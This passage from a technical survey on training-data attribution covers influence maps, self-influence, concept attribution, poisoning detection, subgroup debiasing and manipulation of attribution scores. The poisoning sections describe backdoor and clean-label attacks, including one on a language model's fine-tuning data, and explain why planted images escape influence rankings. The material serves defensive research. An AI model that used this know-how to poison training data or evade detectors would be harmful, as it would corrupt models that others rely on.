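Even a correct list of images does not show which part of each image mattered, so Bacha and George compute how the cosine score changes with each pixel of the training image. This gives a map of the influential regions. If a training photograph contains both a dog and a person, the map highlights the one that matches the query's label.

They tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of a test image and a held-out image. They trained for one step on the held-out image, keeping only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%, so the maps do locate useful pixels. But this test measures the effect of one additional training step, which a gradient predicts almost by design, not the effect of removing an image from the whole training run.

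The maps are most useful for faults that are not visible in the test image. Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep, and the network learned to rely on it when distinguishing sheep from cows. It then misclassified many sheep as cows when the square was absent. A standard heatmap of one such test image highlighted the sheep, because the image contained no square, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted the square.

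### Self-influence on ImageNet

Self-influence, the influence of a training image on its own loss, is the usual score for finding faulty images without a particular query. Schioppa and colleagues computed it for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and ten Arnoldi eigenvectors, and they show random samples from three parts of the ranking. The sampled images from the top tenth were mislabeled, or ambiguous with cluttered backgrounds. Those from near the middle often showed several objects or a busy scene. In those from the bottom tenth, the labeled object usually filled most of the picture.

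Schioppa and colleagues ranked ImageNet training images by self-influence, removed increasing shares from either end of the ranking, and retrained the ResNet-50 each time. Removing images with low self-influence hurt test accuracy more than removing the same number with high self-influence. They suggest that typical images give the network a solid basis for classification, and that this matters more than memorizing unusual ones.

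The experiment doesn't test removing images at random for comparison, so it can't show whether the low-scoring images are especially valuable or the high-scoring ones especially dispensable. Also, if easy classes have low self-influence, deleting the lowest-scoring images would remove many images from those classes, and the resulting class imbalance alone would lower accuracy.

High self-influence is a reason to inspect an image rather than delete it, because many high-scoring images are correctly labeled pictures of difficult scenes. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the images their networks had memorized lowers test accuracy. At five seconds per image, one person could look through the top tenth of ImageNet ranked by self-influence, about 128,000 images, in about 180 hours.

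### False labels on a vision transformer

To test how well self-influence finds wrong labels, Schioppa and colleagues gave false labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images and ranked the images by self-influence, using their fine-tuned vision transformer. They report the AUC, which is the chance (as a percentage) that a randomly chosen mislabeled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. It was between 93.1 and 94.2 for Arnoldi, which uses curvature, and between 93.2 and 94.0 for random projection, which ignores it. Using more eigenvectors or more of the network's parameters made little difference. They suggest that accounting for curvature may be unnecessary for this task and model.

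Simply flagging every image whose given label differs from the network's prediction would probably have done better. The network classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, so this method would have caught nearly all the false labels and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the correct ones, for an AUC of about 99. It would have worked so well because the network had never trained on the false labels.

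Finding false labels that were in the training set is harder, because a network can memorize them. Schioppa and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment with the larger network, training it for ten times as long. The average precision changed dramatically:

| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 100 epochs with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 95.0 | 43.6 | 87.3 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 92.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 |
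| Random projection, 100 directions | 93.9 | 43.6 | 83.4 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 94.0 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 98.7 | 72.1 | 99.0 |

Without weight decay, the network overfitted. Once it fits a false label, the gradient for that image shrinks, so the image no longer stands out. TracIn with ten checkpoints was less affected, presumably because some of them came from before the network had memorized the labels. When cleaning ImageNet, how long the network trained and which checkpoints are available may matter more than the choice of curvature matrix.

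None of these results validate the influence of one image on another. Self-influence involves only one gradient, and a wrong label usually makes that gradient large enough to stand out whether or not the method uses curvature. Explaining a prediction depends on the angle between two different gradients and on the sign of the influence. Replacing every score between two different images with a random number would not change the AUC for finding false labels. Schioppa and colleagues describe this kind of retrieval as a proxy, used because the true influences are unknown, and leave its relevance to other tasks for further research.

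### Concepts instead of single predictions

Explaining the prediction for a single image can be a poor way to find where a classifier learned a general concept, such as snakes. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) instead uses a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations of a hidden layer. The method freezes the layers below the probe and uses TRAK to trace the probe's output to the original training images, combining the scores from networks with different seeds.

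Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put the concept directly into the influence formula. If $a(q)$ contains the activations for a query and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, the score is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Only the query's gradient changes, so any iHVP solver still works. The experiments are all on language models. For image generators, *Concept-TRAK* (2025) defines the target as the probability that a generated picture contains the concept.

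A study of gorillas shows why concept scores need the same care as scores for single predictions. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to recognize individual gorillas and trained probes for sex and age on its activations. They split the sex probe's output into contributions from the training images. Blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from females, contributed disproportionately. Yet when the researchers removed all images of any one gorilla and refitted the probe, its accuracy on new gorillas hardly changed. The training images contained so much repeated information that the probe did not need any one gorilla, even one with a large contribution.

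However, they refitted only the probe. The vision transformer had already learned from the removed gorilla image, so the experiment doesn't measure the image's influence on the transformer's features. Feldman and Zhang had the same problem when they retrained only the last layer.

### Scoring images by information

Influence functions add up the scores of single images, which misjudges duplicates. Tailor and colleagues score whole sets instead, by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. Images with similar network gradients are informative about each other. If $v(D)$ is the variance of the query's output given the training set $D$, the information lost by removing a set $S$ is

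$$\tfrac12\log\frac{v(D\setminus S)}{v(D)}.$$

Suppose only two training images are relevant to a query, and they are identical. Suppose also that the variance is 1 without either image and that each label has a noise variance of 0.1. The variance is then $1/11$ with one copy and $1/21$ with both. Removing one copy loses 0.32 units of information and removing both loses 1.52, but the two single scores add up to only 0.65.

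The variance does not depend on the training labels, so a wrong label does not raise an image's score. This makes the method suitable for explaining predictions but not for finding wrong labels.

Tailor and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 correctly classified queries, they removed the highest-scoring training images of the same class, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the prediction became wrong. Their method did best for every number of removed images, but TRAK came very close. On FashionMNIST, their method clearly beat the others. In a separate data-poisoning test, it found nearly all of the planted images, but so did a simple comparison of the network's features.

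A related score measures how much a set of images reduces uncertainty when the model trains on that set alone. A new network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen with this score reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for 500 random images, 23.2% for images chosen with EK-FAC influence, and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of the influence-based methods' shortfall came from unbalanced classes. Their results improved considerably when every method had to pick equally from each class, though they still did worse than this score. Class imbalance could also have distorted the ImageNet removal experiment.

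Nobody seems to have tried the information scores on ImageNet. Tailor and colleagues store 4,096 numbers per CIFAR-10 image. Storing as many for each image in ImageNet's training set would take 21 gigabytes, so storage would not be an obstacle. It is unknown whether 4,096 numbers are enough for a network with 1,000 classes.

### Checks to demand

Before accepting that a set of training images is "responsible" for a prediction, a reader should ask for the following:

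1. **The selection rules.** Garima and colleagues dropped misclassified training images, Schioppa and colleagues kept only likely labels, and Tailor and colleagues considered only the query's class. Each filter makes a list look better regardless of the scores.
2. **Lists for unrelated queries.** If the same images keep appearing, they are probably outliers with long gradients.
3. **A list from a network with random weights.** If it looks much the same, the explanation reflects the pictures rather than anything the network learned.
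4. **The share of the total influence.** Five images may be the top five and still account for almost none of the prediction. Feldman and Zhang found no strongly influential image for 97% of ImageNet's validation images, so for most queries the honest answer may be that no small set is responsible.
5. **Retraining without the set.** The query's loss should rise by more than it does after removing equally many random images of the same classes, and by more than it does after removing the query's nearest neighbors in the network's features. Each comparison needs several seeds.

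Retraining is the most informative check, but with three sets to remove and five seeds for each, it takes 15 full training runs. The same runs can test many explanations if one chooses, say, 100 queries from different classes and removes the top 100 images for each. That deletes at most 10,000 images, or 0.8% of ImageNet, and most images removed for one query should have little effect on the others.

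## Detecting poisoned data and improving robustness

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change a model's behavior. Some attacks lower the model's accuracy. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because they change the predictions on a few chosen images and leave test accuracy almost the same. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern, such as a small patch, to some training images and usually mislabels them. The network then misclassifies new images that contain the trigger. Other attacks change the prediction on a chosen test image without modifying that image. Clean-label attacks keep the training labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't expose them.

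Attribution could help a defender estimate how vulnerable a model is to poisoning, trace a bad prediction to the poisoned images, and decide which training images to remove. It can also guide removal when nobody has tampered with the data but the network performs poorly on some group of images.

### How much one altered image can do

Koh and Liang tested how vulnerable a network is to poisoned training data, using ImageNet pictures of dogs and fish. For each of the 591 test images (out of 600) that their network classified correctly, they looked for changes to the training images, too small for a person to see, that would make the retrained network misclassify it. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 test images (57%). Changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. In another test, altering one ambiguous picture of a dog and a fish flipped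 the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of one dog.

The alterations moved an image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that average distance when measured in the network's features. A defender who inspects features might therefore find them.

Koh and Liang suggest measuring a model's exposure to poisoning by using the influence function to estimate how fast a query's loss changes as the pixels of a training image change. They did not test whether predictions are easier to flip for queries with higher values.

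Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of their network, so the problem was convex, with a single best solution that retraining reliably finds. In a network trained from scratch, an altered image would also affect the features, and random differences between runs could hide its effect. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates match retraining poorly in such networks. Each image also has about 700 times less weight in ImageNet than in a set of 1,800 images, and Koh and Liang expect attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

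Their study is good evidence about fine-tuning a top layer on a small dataset, a common way to build a classifier. It doesn't show that one image can flip a prediction of a network trained on all of ImageNet, or that influence functions could measure that risk.

### Why planted images can escape a ranking

Tracing an attack by ranking training images by their influence on a misclassified image can fail, even when the planted images look nothing like the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) show this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained ResNet-9s to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. Without the added zeros, the networks labeled new zeros almost at random. With them, the networks labeled every new zero an airplane, so the 150 images clearly determined the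 prediction. Yet neither influence functions nor TracIn consistently ranked zeros among the top five training images for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

This happens because the network learns the planted images too well. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the clean images, so their gradients were much shorter. If a clean image's label gets a probability of 0.9, its gradient is about 1,000 times as long as that of an otherwise similar planted image whose label gets 0.9999. Even if the planted image's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, and the clean image's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the query's, the clean image gets a dot product ten times as large.

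Using curvature does not solve the problem, because the planted images act as a group. Suppose there are two classes, and $m$ planted images and the query share a direction in parameter space that no clean image uses. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the network gives the attacker's label on all of them. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian and no damping, the estimated rise in the query's loss on removing one planted image is

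$$\frac{1-\pi}{m\,\pi}.$$

For $m=150$ and $\pi=0.9999$, this is about $7\times10^{-7}$. That is a reasonable estimate for removing one image, since the network can still learn the same thing from the other 149. But the 150 estimates add up to only 0.0001, whereas removing all the planted images would raise the loss by about 0.69, or 7,000 times as much, if the network could only guess without them. Even exact leave-one-out scores would therefore miss these images.

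### Renormalized influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. This resembles RelatIF but does not require a separate solve for every training image. Their main method, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), is TracIn with cosines in place of dot products:

$$\text{GAS}(q,z)=\sum_c \alpha_c\,\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta_c)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_c)}{\|\nabla L(q,\theta_c)\|\,\|\nabla L(z,\theta_c)\|},$$

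where $\theta_c$ are saved checkpoints and $\alpha_c$ the learning rates, up to a constant factor. As with false labels, checkpoints from early in training help. A variant, GAS-L, normalizes each layer separately. In one of their ResNet-9 experiments, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they would otherwise dominate the score.

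In the experiment with zeros, every renormalized method consistently ranked zeros as the top five images. Renormalizing ordinary influence functions also helped against all four published attacks that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, usually increasing the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure close to average precision) about tenfold.

The four attacks cover speech, text and images. The speech and image backdoors used small networks trained from scratch, with about 3,000 recordings and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The text attack planted 50 examples among 67,349 in the fine-tuning data of a language model. The clean-label image attack planted 50 among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, used to fine-tune a ResNet-9. Starting from one known target, the defense removes the training examples with unusually high scores, retrains, and repeats until the model no longer gives the attacker's label:

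| Attack | Planted examples removed, GAS | Planted examples removed, GAS-L | Clean examples removed, GAS | Clean examples removed, GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 98.1% | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 92.3% | 0.50% | 0.73% |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 65.1% | 58.6% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Test accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The attack's success on the known target always dropped to zero because the removal continues until it does, so the effect on other targets is more informative. For the image backdoor, the success rate on other images with the trigger fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L.

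The defender may not know which test images are targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test images with an unusually large number of highly influential training examples, since most predictions have many weak influences and few strong ones. This method identified the targets of the two backdoor attacks and the text attack almost perfectly. For the clean-label attack, which has one target at a time, the target's mean reciprocal rank was above 0.8, where 1 would mean that the target always ranked first.

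A simpler detector, which ranks test images by their distance to the nearest training images in the network's features, found the targets of the image backdoor nearly as well as GAS but did worse on the other attacks. For the clean-label attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd compare their method with Deep k-NN, which discards training images whose nearest neighbors in the features have a different label. Its developers reported that it removed 4.3% of the clean images on average, over a hundred times the share that GAS or GAS-L removed. The 4.3% figure comes from a different experiment, but one that Hammoudeh and Lowd consider easier.

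Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knows about GAS and tries to keep the planted images' scores low. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding those images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the attack succeeded less often. The method can still fail if there are very few planted images, or if they make up so much of the data (10%, for example) that they no longer stand out. An attacker could also plant images designed to make the defender delete clean data, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much can be removed before a person investigates.

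None of these experiments used ImageNet. There, every round of removal would require another full training run.

### Later tests on image models

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li et al., 2024) tested EK-FAC and TRAK as detectors of poisoned images, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Depending on the attack and dataset, 125 to 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Thresholding the EK-FAC scores for a known target identified only a few of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged many clean ones.

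Their own method also uses EK-FAC, but it measures how the influence scores change when the target image is altered. They give the target a random label and blur, recolor or rotate it, then recompute every training image's influence. The scores of planted images consistently drop, because the new label breaks their link with the target. Clean images' scores show no consistent pattern, so the method flags only images whose scores fall sharply under nearly all the transformations. On ImageNet, each transformed copy would be a separate query.

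Li and colleagues report that retraining or otherwise correcting the network after this detection worked best in every setting they tried, though the evidence again comes from small datasets and the method needs at least one known target. They also tested two simpler detectors that use the last hidden layer's activations. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and discards the smaller if they are clearly separate, and spectral signatures flag images that lie far out along the main direction of variation.

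Finding only some of the planted images may not be enough to stop an attack. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple patch backdoor still worked after a random half of the planted images were removed. The network can still learn the trigger from the remaining half, which is the same group effect that makes single scores small. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-label test, removing about 60% was enough, but they removed the most influential images first and had only one target to correct.

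A defender without the training data can still use influence to flag suspicious inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does this with only the trained network and a small set of trusted images. It uses the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues to check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted images. A weak correlation suggests that the network is handling the input unusually, but the method does not trace the attack to training images. Across seven backdoor attacks and four small image datasets, its average defense effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

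Keenan and colleagues also argue that a hidden backdoor should lie mainly in flat directions of the loss on clean data, because a change along a steep direction would affect ordinary predictions. They confirmed this in a toy model. If it also holds for ImageNet networks, Arnoldi methods could discard most of the evidence of a backdoor, because they keep only the eigenvectors for the few steepest directions.

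### Removing images to help the worst-served subgroup

A network can also do badly on some images because of accidental patterns in its training data. If most of the young people in a set of portraits are women and most of the old people are men, a network may guess age from gender and so misjudge the age of old women. The usual measure of this problem is worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the subgroup it classifies worst.

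Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK scores to find the training images that lower it. They average each training image's scores over the validation images in every subgroup, then combine the averages, giving more weight to subgroups with a high loss:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}},$$

where $\tau_i(g)$ is the average score of training image $i$ for subgroup $g$, and $\ell_g$ is the subgroup's loss. They remove every image with a negative $A_i$ and retrain. For example, suppose two subgroups have losses of 1.5 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An image with a score of −2 for the first and 4 for the second has $A_i\approx-0.39$ and is dropped, although its plain average is positive.

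D3M needs subgroup labels for the validation images but not for the training images. A second version, Auto-D3M, needs neither, because it finds subgroups by looking for validation images that depend on different training images from the rest of their class. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | DFR | Best method with subgroup labels for training data |
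|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age (faces, young or old) | 56.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| CelebA-Blond (faces, blond or not) | 45.9 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Waterbirds (land or water birds) | 57.9 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 77.7 |

DFR is a simpler method that retrains only the last layer on a balanced validation set. It beat D3M on Waterbirds, where the validation set contains more images of the worst subgroup than the training set does. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CelebA and fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds.

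On CelebA-Age, equalizing the subgroups would mean removing 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, whereas D3M removed about 10,000 and reached a higher worst-group accuracy. Many of the lowest-scoring images were mislabeled, so part of the gain probably comes from removing label errors. Mislabeled images are much easier to find with attribution than planted images that the model has learned well.

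Jain and colleagues then applied both versions to four ImageNet classes. This is evidence from the full 1,000-class problem, with a tenth of the training images held out for validation. For D3M, a person sorted the validation images into subgroups. The worst-group accuracies in percent were:

| Class | What separates the subgroups | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat or not | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
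| Tench (a fish) | Person in the picture or not | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet stayed between 63.7% and 64.0%. The gains are encouraging because they come from actual retraining, but each class has only 50 test images. In a subgroup of 25, one image changes accuracy by four percentage points, so Auto-D3M's gain on tench could easily be chance. The ImageNet experiments also lack a comparison with removing the same number of random images from the same class.

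D3M's task is easier than tracing a single prediction because it averages scores over many validation images, which reduces the noise in each score, and can succeed even if some of the images it removes were harmless. Its success therefore supports using TRAK scores to choose groups of images to remove, but provides little evidence of how well an influence function computed on one network explains one mistake.

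### Manipulating the scores themselves

People may also want to use attribution to decide how much to pay data suppliers, which gives suppliers a reason to inflate their scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) shows that they can do this in ordinary training, where one party holds all the data.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. Its main score was a version of the Shapley value, which averages how much a participant improves the model when added to different groups of other participants. The experiments used three networks on each of CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), usually with ten participants.

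A participant that ranked last could raise its score considerably by adding synthetic training data. It rose to second, fourth or sixth place on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and to between fifth and seventh on the other two datasets. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its share of the total credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Synthetic data could also inflate leave-one-out scores, which are computed by removing one participant. A participant that already ranked near the top gained little or nothing.

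The manipulation had mixed effects on accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it preserves accuracy. Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose by 7.1 points in one. Where it rose, the participant may have deserved some of the extra credit because the synthetic data covered classes that were rare or missing in their real data, but someone paying for real data would still be misled.

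A standard defense that discards unusual updates did not help. It identified the manipulating participant with precision and recall of at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 for picking one of the ten participants at random.

These scores apply to whole participants rather than single images, and are calculated from measured changes in the model's performance, not with influence functions. The manipulation therefore did not depend on errors in a Hessian approximation, and a more accurate iHVP alone would not prevent it.
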